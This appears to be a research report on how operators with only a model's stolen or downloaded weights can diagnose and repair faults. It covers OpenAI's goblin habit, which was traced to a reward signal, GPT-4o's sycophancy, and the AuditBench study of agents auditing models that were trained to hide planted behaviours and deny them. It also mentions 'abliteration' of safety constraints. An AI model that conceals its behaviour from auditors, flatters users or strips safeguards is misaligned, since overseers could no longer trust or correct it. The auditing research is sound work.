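# Diagnosing and repairing a frontier AI model with only its weights

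## What a developer can consult and what a copy of the weights contains

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Such models differ from one another almost entirely in their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. RAND, an American research organization, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

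A model may flatter its users, invent references or refuse harmless requests, even though its developer, the company that trained it, did not intend this. To find the cause, the developer can look beyond the model itself to the training text, the scores that guided later training and earlier versions of the model, and can ask the engineers what they remember. A thief who has copied the weights cannot do this, and neither can a firm that has lawfully downloaded them. Both are weights-only operators, meaning they can run and modify the model but hold only its weights and the few small files needed to run it. How well such an operator can diagnose and repair a fault depends first on what the developer has and the operator lacks.

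### How developers train a model and what each stage leaves behind

Most developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep their training process private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its smaller Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developers start from random weights and feed the network text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and then on a batch of long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters,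 all this took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the first finished version. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies but does not yet act as an assistant.

Training leaves a large record, including the pool of source text, the mix the developers drew from it, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists what else a team needs to replicate a run: software revisions and patches, random seeds, raw logs, and the configuration after every override, since the typed command alone does not determine what the machines did. It also warns that not every archived run has every item, so even a developer's own record can be incomplete.

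Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team trained the model first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training uses those scores, called the reward signal, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a mathematics answer by checking it against the known result, but somebody has to design a judge for open-ended chat. Training with a badly designed judge can instill a habit that appears in no training text, so the prompts, sampled answers and scores from this stage are important evidence for an investigator. OpenAI had such material when it traced the cause of its models' tendency to mention goblins.

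A developer can also consult the training attempts it rejected. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for supervised fine-tuning, and they ran the 100-billion-token phase of the 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel before merging models and choosing among the results. If a fault appears at one learning rate and not at another, the developer has a clue to its cause, but someone with only the final weights has no rejected attempts to compare.

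These records are useful only if the developer can tell which model each one belongs to. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes one way to keep track. When the team converts a checkpoint into the file format its servers use to run the model, its software writes a manifest that names the training run, the checkpoint and the earlier stage the run started from. The manifest is in the same directory as the weights, so a thief who copied the whole directory might get it too, but the records it names would still be on the developer's machines.

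### What the copy holds, and what it lacks

A copy takes up little storage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights the company released publicly. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in 60.8 GiB, and the smaller has 20.9 billion in 12.8 GiB. The weights come with a tokenizer, which is the table and rules that cut text into tokens. For gpt-oss, the table has 201,088 entries. A configuration file gives the network's dimensions, such as the number of layers, which is 36 for the larger model and 24 for the smaller.

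There may also be a chat template, which specifies how to lay out a conversation as one stretch of text, with special markers to show who wrote what. The model's behavior depends on this template. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, the template contains the switch that turns on step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss needs its own format to perform at its best, and that software running it should remove old reasoning from earlier turns. An operator without the right template may therefore cause the fault they are investigating.

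Nor does a copy of the weights amount to a copy of the product. OpenAI points out that people who run gpt-oss may have to add safeguards of their own to match the protections around the models it serves itself. The main gaps for a diagnosis, however, are these:

| What the operator lacks | The question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Training data from all stages | Which examples taught the behavior, and how common were they? |
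| Reward records and training logs | Did the scoring favor the behavior, and when did it begin to spread? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At which stage did the behavior first appear? |
| The base model | Did post-training create the behavior, or was it there already? |
| Tools built for this particular model | Which internal features produce the behavior? |
| Staff | Why did the developer choose this recipe, and what did it try and drop? |

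The base model is strictly one more checkpoint, but it has its own row because developers often release it when they release no other. They don't always do so. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no public base model.

The know-how in the last row is the hardest to copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts it with weights, which a company can lock up on a few servers. One training recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and never fully write it down. However, the study also notes that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

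### What holding the weights makes possible

An operator with the weights can still do much more than a paying customer of the developer's service. The clearest example is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples that the operator chooses. It can change the model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it cheaper still. The operator freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

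W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 16. Training adjusts only A and B. A square matrix 2,880 wide, the width of gpt-oss's internal vectors, holds about 8.3 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it holds 92,160, or roughly 1 percent. Because W stays intact, the operator can remove the correction later.

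Fine-tuning can help diagnose a model's failure as well as repair it. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes work at IBM on a model that wrote correct queries in the database language GraphQL only about 20 percent of the time. Better prompts raised this to 27 percent. When the team added the test questions themselves to the training data, accuracy rose to 96 percent, and they concluded that the model had lacked exposure to GraphQL rather than the capacity for it. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a model can memorize test answers. The next result is stronger evidence, since training on 10,000 separate examples raised accuracy to 50 percent, and mixing those examples with about a million general ones raised it to 60 percent. An operator with suitable examples could run the same experiment on a stolen model.

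Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a vector of 2,880 numbers. Researchers call a method black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The investigator writes prompts and studies the answers, sometimes along with the probabilities of individual tokens. White-box methods read or change the activations or the weights. An investigator might record activations on prompts that trigger a fault and on similar prompts that do not, compute the difference, and cancel it during a run to see whether the fault disappears.

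Customers of a closed service are mostly limited to black-box tools. A weights-only operator can use both black-box and white-box tools, but someone has to build some of the white-box tools for each model first. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into features a person can interpret. People already use access to the weights to remove behavior that developers put in on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", which removes a model's safety constraints.

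### Four tasks that come apart

"Diagnosing and repairing" a model covers four tasks: describing a fault, explaining its mechanism inside the model, finding its origin in training, and repairing it. The later tasks don't always depend on the earlier ones, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant misreads dates. Its operator tests a few thousand invoices and finds that it reads 03/04 on British invoices as March 4, but only when the total exceeds £10,000. This describes the error without explaining it. Using white-box tools, she then finds a pattern in the activations that marks a document as American. Large sums strengthen the pattern, and when she cancels it, the assistant reads the dates correctly. She now knows the mechanism but not its origin. Perhaps most large invoices in the pretraining text were American, or perhaps a reward program checked dates against an answer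 key in American format, and either history could leave the same pattern in the weights.

None of this guarantees a repair. If she permanently deletes the pattern, the assistant may start to misread American invoices. A few hundred corrected examples might fix the fault before she understands it, but then she couldn't tell whether the faulty answer key, if there was one, also damaged something she has not thought to test.

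Shbita and colleagues report a real case much like this, in which the team described a fault, found its origin and repaired it without needing to know the mechanism. An IBM model performed badly at filling in missing code in the middle of a file; its code was mostly right, but the indentation was off. The team found that the training examples split code at logical boundaries, so the missing middle rarely contained any indentation. They split the code at random points instead and fine-tuned the base model on the new data. The share of single-line gaps filled correctly at the first attempt rose from 0.15 to 0.72, though the lower figure is for the assistant version, so the change of starting model may account for part of the gain. The team needed the training data to find the origin. Without it, an outsider who noticed the bad indentation could probably have guessed at a remedy, but could not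 have confirmed the cause.

### Who is in this position, and what open models can tell us about stolen ones

Some operators who have only a model's weights are thieves. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of work with RAND, describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Lawful operators are far easier to find. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the Cursor coding platform, as companies that deploy Chinese models with public weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in the joint report behind that story, found such use widespread and hard to track, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. A company worried about such differences in a model it already runs has to diagnose them with only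 the weights.

There is almost no evidence about stolen models. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on a congressman's letters to five AI companies, notes that few cases of stolen weights have come to light, and thieves do not publish their debugging results. Research on openly released models is the best substitute, and a reasonable one because these releases usually lack the same records as a stolen copy. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses "open-weight" for releases that withhold the exact pretraining text, the order of the samples and the complete training state, and notes that outsiders cannot reconstruct the training run.

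*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured how much developers leave out about pretraining by checking 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to training code or to data that others could replicate. This is partly by definition, because access to code and data helped determine which releases counted as open-weight. The easier criteria are more informative. Of the 27 releases, 23 stated the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. The average score was 5.19 out of 24, and DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. The audit did not cover post-training. OpenAI describes that stage only briefly for gpt-oss, giving a general list of subjects and saying that the methods resemble those it used for an earlier model.

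A smaller group of developers releases everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the code, and the Apertus and Olmo releases include much the same material. With these models, a researcher can try to infer a fault's origin from the final weights alone, then check the conclusion against the records.

Stolen closed models differ from open-weight models in several ways, most of which could make them harder to diagnose and repair. Closed frontier models are probably larger, although their parameter counts aren't published. They also seem to be more capable. CBS News reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, concedes that its strongest open-weight model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A method that works on a model with 20 billion parameters may need too much compute on a far larger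 one, or may work less well.

Researchers studying an open model can also often download its base model and sibling versions, and for popular models they can use tools that others have built and shared. OpenAI, for example, published a guide to gpt-oss's chat format, with working code. Someone who stole a closed model would find no public base model, sibling versions or tools for it, and could hardly ask for help in a public forum. Results on open models are therefore likely to overstate what a thief could do. Resources may have the opposite effect, since a state that stole a frontier model could put more computers and people on the problem than the university groups that do much of the published work.

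## OpenAI's goblins: a cause traced with the full training record

In late 2025 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Each instance was harmless, but they became more common from one model to the next, and OpenAI eventually traced the habit to one of the scores it had used in reinforcement learning. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the search in enough detail for us to examine which record the company used at each step and whether someone with only the weights could have done the same.

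### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

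A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time the company found where the goblins were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and creature words were especially common among those who had chosen "Nerdy". That choice added a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation, which called for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 percent of responses shared the remaining 33.3 percent of mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

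(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt makes playful words more likely, which explains part of this gap. But goblins also seemed to grow more common with each release, and OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The task had to be the same because some requests, such as one for a fantasy story, may call for a goblin. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words. That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

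The reward alone did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company tracked how often the model used creature words during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the prompt, they roughly tripled without it too, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it.

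Finally, the company searched the supervised fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the two words. It thinks the habit was reinforced by a feedback loop in which the reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and OpenAI then reused the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. The investigation also found suspect mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

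| Step | Record OpenAI used | Could a weights-only operator repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the rise | ChatGPT traffic before and after a launch | In part. They can measure the current rate on their own prompts but have no earlier version for comparison. |
| Find the concentration | Traffic labeled by personality | In part. They can try many system prompts, and may or may not think of a nerdy one. |
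| Compare scored outputs | Reinforcement-learning outputs and their scores | No. |
| Follow the rate over training | Samples taken as training went on | No. They can compare only the final rates with and without a prompt. |
| Search the examples | Fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 | No, though sampling the model would reveal the other creatures. |

An operator who did everything the table allows could describe the fault well, and might well guess that someone had rewarded playfulness. But they could not rule out that no reward was involved and that the fine-tuning examples came from writers who liked goblins.

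OpenAI also did not report the direct test of its explanation, which would have been to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else. The reward's preference for creature words is well supported, but the claim that the habit spread from Nerdy to everything else rests mainly on two rates that rose together.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread on two small open models. They fine-tuned the models to mention goblins under one system prompt at a time, then measured how often the models mentioned them under other prompts. A habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. After training under a playful prompt, however, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. Across four trained habits, the more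 a training prompt's activations resembled those of the model's default state, the further the habit spread (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models). Training a model under the default prompt first also made habits it later learned under other prompts spread further.

So a habit trained under one prompt can appear under others, but a playful prompt may keep it fairly well confined. If the same is true of ChatGPT's models, reusing answers as fine-tuning data could have spread the goblin habit more than direct transfer did. The comparison is loose, since Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI's goblins came from reinforcement learning on a far more capable model.

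### GPT-5.5 got an instruction instead of a cure

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's traffic once Nerdy was gone. That drop would be expected if two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy users, so it is only weak evidence about the cause in training.

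These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet creature words were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and it appeared in the prompt twice. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

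So although OpenAI had the full training record, it relied on a prompt change for the model it was about to ship, a remedy available to anyone who can edit the prompt. Knowing the origin of a fault is most useful to someone who will train another model. A thief who only wants to use the stolen model needs this knowledge less, and can also try to fine-tune the habit away.

### GPT-4o and the limits of a full record

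A developer may fail to identify a cause even with all its records. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

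OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) appeared four days later and presents its causal account as an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI thought each may have contributed to the fault once they were combined. The most specific suspected cause was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

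Sycophancy is much harder to count than goblins. A program can find every "goblin" in a million outputs, but there is no clear line between excessive agreement and ordinary politeness, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model; only some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The cause was also hard to isolate because several changes could have contributed. To separate the effects of just three changes, OpenAI would have to train as many as eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and its report describes no such experiment.

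OpenAI did not need the answer to repair the model, because it could restore a version it knew was better. Someone who had stolen only the April update could have rewritten the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the Sunday, but would have had no earlier version to restore.

### Tracing odd outputs through the pretraining data

Both of OpenAI's cases concern post-training. Pretraining uses far more text, which the developer has usually collected, filtered and partly generated in many separate steps, any of which can go wrong. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes how a team looked for such errors while training an open model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. Six data pipelines had produced the 1,053 subsets of training data through more than 30 processing stages.

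The team gave two trial models greetings and other simple prompts, and describes three odd patterns in the responses. When prompted with only the word "deepseek", the model wrote something that looked like a secret access key, followed by the same block of configuration text repeated many times. Asked to recommend a dinner, it instead wrote a multiple-choice question that began "Does this sentence make sense?" and answered it. A marker announcing a new example set off an endless series of nearly identical division problems.

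For each pattern, AI agents wrote a detector and ran it over all 1,053 subsets. People decided which matches to pursue first. The agents traced the suspect subsets back through their pipelines, inspecting the intermediate data at each stage until they found where the defect entered. The access key came from configuration files that the team had not cleaned properly before adding them to the code data. The multiple-choice question came from synthetic examples in a public question-answering collection. In the third case, the team's own generator of synthetic problems used prompts with too little variety. After people approved the fixes, the team changed the relevant stages and evaluated the model again.

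An outsider with the weights could have seen all three patterns, since they appeared in the model's outputs. The outsider might also have found the public question-answering collection by searching the web for the repeated question. But they could not have established which collection the developer had used or which filter had let the examples through.

Some faults do not show in the text a model writes. The same model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks, and in one trial a few layers distributed the work very unevenly. The agents searched more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings. They narrowed the cause to a change in the code that penalizes uneven use, and to how that change interacted with the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. An operator can measure uneven use in a finished model by running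 it and counting the tokens each subnetwork receives, but has no code history to search. Even with that history, the team could not tell how much each setting had helped, because it changed several together when it fixed the problem.

### Searching for the words themselves

The detectors in *No Second Run* and OpenAI's search for "goblin" both start from a pattern the investigator already has in mind. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs no such pattern. It takes any answer from one of the Allen Institute's fully open Olmo models and searches the training data for word-for-word matches to passages in that answer. For the largest model covered, the training data contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples.

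Liu and colleagues made the search fast by sorting every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A program can then find a passage in a few dozen steps instead of reading all the data. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear in the training data, keeps those with the most unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. In one example, the model solved a competition math problem, and a line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data.

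Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model might have produced the same line without that document, and a document can shape an answer without sharing its wording. The method also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

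In the goblin case, such a tool would probably have found the creature-filled examples in the fine-tuning data, but not the reward that had favored them. It also requires the complete training data, so someone who has only the weights cannot use it.

### Influence functions: estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples caused a given behavior. Ideally, an investigator would remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

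I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the answer under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(q) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on the answer would rise if that weight increased slightly, and ∇L(z) does the same for the document. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates which way the weights would have moved if training had left the document out. Multiplying the result by ∇L(q) estimates how that move would have changed the loss on the answer. A large positive score means the answer would have been less likely without the document.

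For a single weight, if the two gradients are 3 and 2 and the curvature is 6, the score is 3 × 2 / 6 = 1. If the curvature is 2, the score is 3, because the same gradient moves the weight further where the loss is flatter.

This is much harder for real models. H has an entry for every pair of weights, more than 10²² entries for gpt-oss-120b, so every practical method replaces it with an approximation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for large networks. Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of removing one document.

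They then tested whether the scores identified the right text. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one small model with the sentences that contained it and another with every such sentence they could find removed. Where only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. The best method reached 86 percent for one grammatical pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", and about half for two others. It reached only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", although an ordinary keyword search found those perfectly. The best result for facts was 35 percent.

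The result for facts may slightly understate how well the method works. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models had evidently learned much of this material from other sentences. Many of the high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, for instance because they mentioned Paris but not France. These scores may accurately reflect how a model learns, but they are of little help to an investigator looking for one bad document.

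Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. The well-known method TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 did. Keyword search worked well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

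The usual loss causes part of the trouble. If the model gives a word the probability p, the gradient for that word contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the words that state it, so those words contribute little to the gradient. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document by its most influential words instead of the average over all of them. The share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of facts. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining cut the model's accuracy by 8 percent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 percent with the new loss.

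Attribution is improving quickly, at least on small models and simple facts, but a developer would still be wise to run a keyword search alongside it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found in *DATE-LM* that no attribution method was best at every task and that simpler techniques often did about as well.

A weights-only operator can do part of this calculation. They can compute ∇L(q) for any answer and ∇L(z) for any document they have. But they cannot score documents they don't have, and because H is an average over the training data, they would have to estimate it from other text. They could use Wikipedia and other public collections that the developer probably trained on, or any training text they managed to extract from the model. A high score for a Wikipedia article would mean that training on it would push the model toward the answer, but it would not show whether the developer had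 trained on it.

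## AuditBench: finding planted behaviors without the training data

An operator without the training data can still question the model and study its activations. To measure how often this works, researchers need models whose faults they already know, because nobody can be sure that an investigator's answer about a real fault is right. They therefore plant a behavior by deliberately training a fault into a model, then test whether an investigator who has not been told about the fault can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models and had an AI agent investigate them with 13 different sets of tools.

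### Fifty-six models with a known fault

All 56 models began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each copy to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some show up in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others appear only on certain subjects, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or invented citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. In one of the narrowest, the model constantly praises researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, but treats everyone else normally.

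Half of the models learned their behavior from demonstrations. The team had another model act out the behavior in 3,000 conversations and added 3,000 ordinary ones so that PRISM-4 would otherwise behave normally. The other half of the models learned from documents. For each behavior, the team generated 40,000 invented texts describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Once a model has learned from these texts that PRISM-4 flatters people, a system prompt that introduces it as PRISM-4 is enough to make it flatter them.

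Many of the models then described their hidden behavior when asked. In an earlier account of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents did so in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and the models trained on demonstrations in response to about 9 percent. The team wanted harder targets, so it trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker elicited confessions, and another model rewrote those answers to remove the admission. The team used supervised fine-tuning to train half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. For the other half it used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from bad examples as well as good ones, with the original confessions as the bad examples. KTO reduced the confession rate to about 2 percent or less. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give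 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

### What the investigator had to work with

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, running as an agent. The team told it that PRISM-4 had a planted quirk and instructed it to find the quirk. It questioned the model, kept a research log and tested its hypotheses until it had written 25,000 tokens, then cut its list of suspected behaviors to ten at most. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the list with the true behavior and counted the investigation as a success if any item described it. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool set, or 11,648 in all.

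The agent could always chat with PRISM-4 and write system prompts for it, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. Three of the additional tools manipulate the chat format. With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer, perhaps "My real purpose is to", and lets the model continue. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, such as the heading of an internal memo. All three count as black-box tools, but they require control over the chat template, which an operator with only the weights has and a customer typing into a chat window does not.

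The team also built a scaffolded version of each, in which a second copy of Haiku 4.5 writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the investigator in one batch. The last black-box tool used Petri, an existing auditing agent that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations. It let the investigator read the 50 most suspicious of roughly 318 Petri conversations with each model.

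The white-box tools came in five kinds:

- Honesty steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes. The team computed the vector by subtracting the activations for a deceptive answer from those for an honest one.
- Prefill steering works the same way, but the vector is the difference between openings that invite a confession and bland openings.
- Sparse autoencoders list the interpretable features that are active while the model processes 50 standard questions.
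- The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to activations from an earlier layer, which gives the words the model was leaning toward at that point.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

### Many varied prompts worked better than looking inside

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behavior |
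|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Chat alone was enough for agents to find the behaviors that appear everywhere. In 60 of 64 investigations, they also found one of the more specific behaviors, in which the model, out of concern for animal welfare, withholds information from users who might harm animals. Chat worked poorly for behaviors that need a particular trigger, since an agent that never mentions Anthropic will not see how the model treats Anthropic's researchers.

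Scaffolding produced a large gain because the scaffolded tools tried many different prompts each time, whether or not the agent would have thought to. Deeper access doesn't explain the gain, since the plain versions of the same three tools gave the agent the same access and it did no better with them than with chat. Nor does a more capable model, since Haiku 4.5 wrote the prompts in both cases.

How much this helped depended heavily on how the team had planted the behavior. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 percent of investigations when the team used supervised fine-tuning to train the model not to confess, and in 82.6 percent when it used KTO. Gains were modest on models trained on demonstrations. When KTO was used to train those models not to confess, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat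 by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The scores may be high because a model trained on 40,000 texts about PRISM-4's fault has learned to write such texts, so a prompt that looks like the start of a report can lead it to write another. Real faults seldom come with documents like these. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward that favored answers containing them, not from training on reports about the habit. The models trained on demonstrations are a better guide to such faults, and the results on those models are much less encouraging.

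User sampling had one striking success on them. When the models that praised Anthropic's researchers wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested the models by claiming to work for various employers. It found the favoritism in 14 of 16 investigations of the model trained on demonstrations and 15 of 16 of the model trained on documents, both with supervised fine-tuning against confession. The result for demonstrations is more surprising, because that training had adjusted the model only on the assistant's messages. User sampling revealed something about the training examples as well as the behavior, so it is one of the few tools in the benchmark that gave a clue about a fault's origin.

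White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents, with supervised fine-tuning against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat to 46.9 percent with a white-box tool. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, it stayed at about 34 percent. On KTO models, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations.

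Tools that look inside the model could still help in single cases. One model trained on documents was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent spotted this in only one of 16 investigations by chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features for AI governance and regulation, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight investigations. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, but scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 without looking inside the model. This model was also among the 12 on which the team tuned its tools, so the tools may do worse on a model they were not tuned on.

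A weights-only operator could use the three best tools in the ranking, which need only the model itself and a second language model to write prompts. The sparse autoencoders in the test came from Goodfire, a company that had already built them for this Llama model, and nobody will have done that for a stolen model.

### Having the evidence and missing the diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they gave Haiku 4.5 all of a tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the planted behavior. In another, a judge given the true behavior decided whether each piece of output pointed strongly toward it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

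This is partly because the agent made poor use of its tools. It never called the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract agents from more productive work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and self-preservation, which were not among the planted behaviors. Petri helped with some behaviors that emerge over several turns. In 41 of 64 investigations, agents with Petri recognized a model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they recognized the animal welfare behavior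 in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering was worse because it made models report faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

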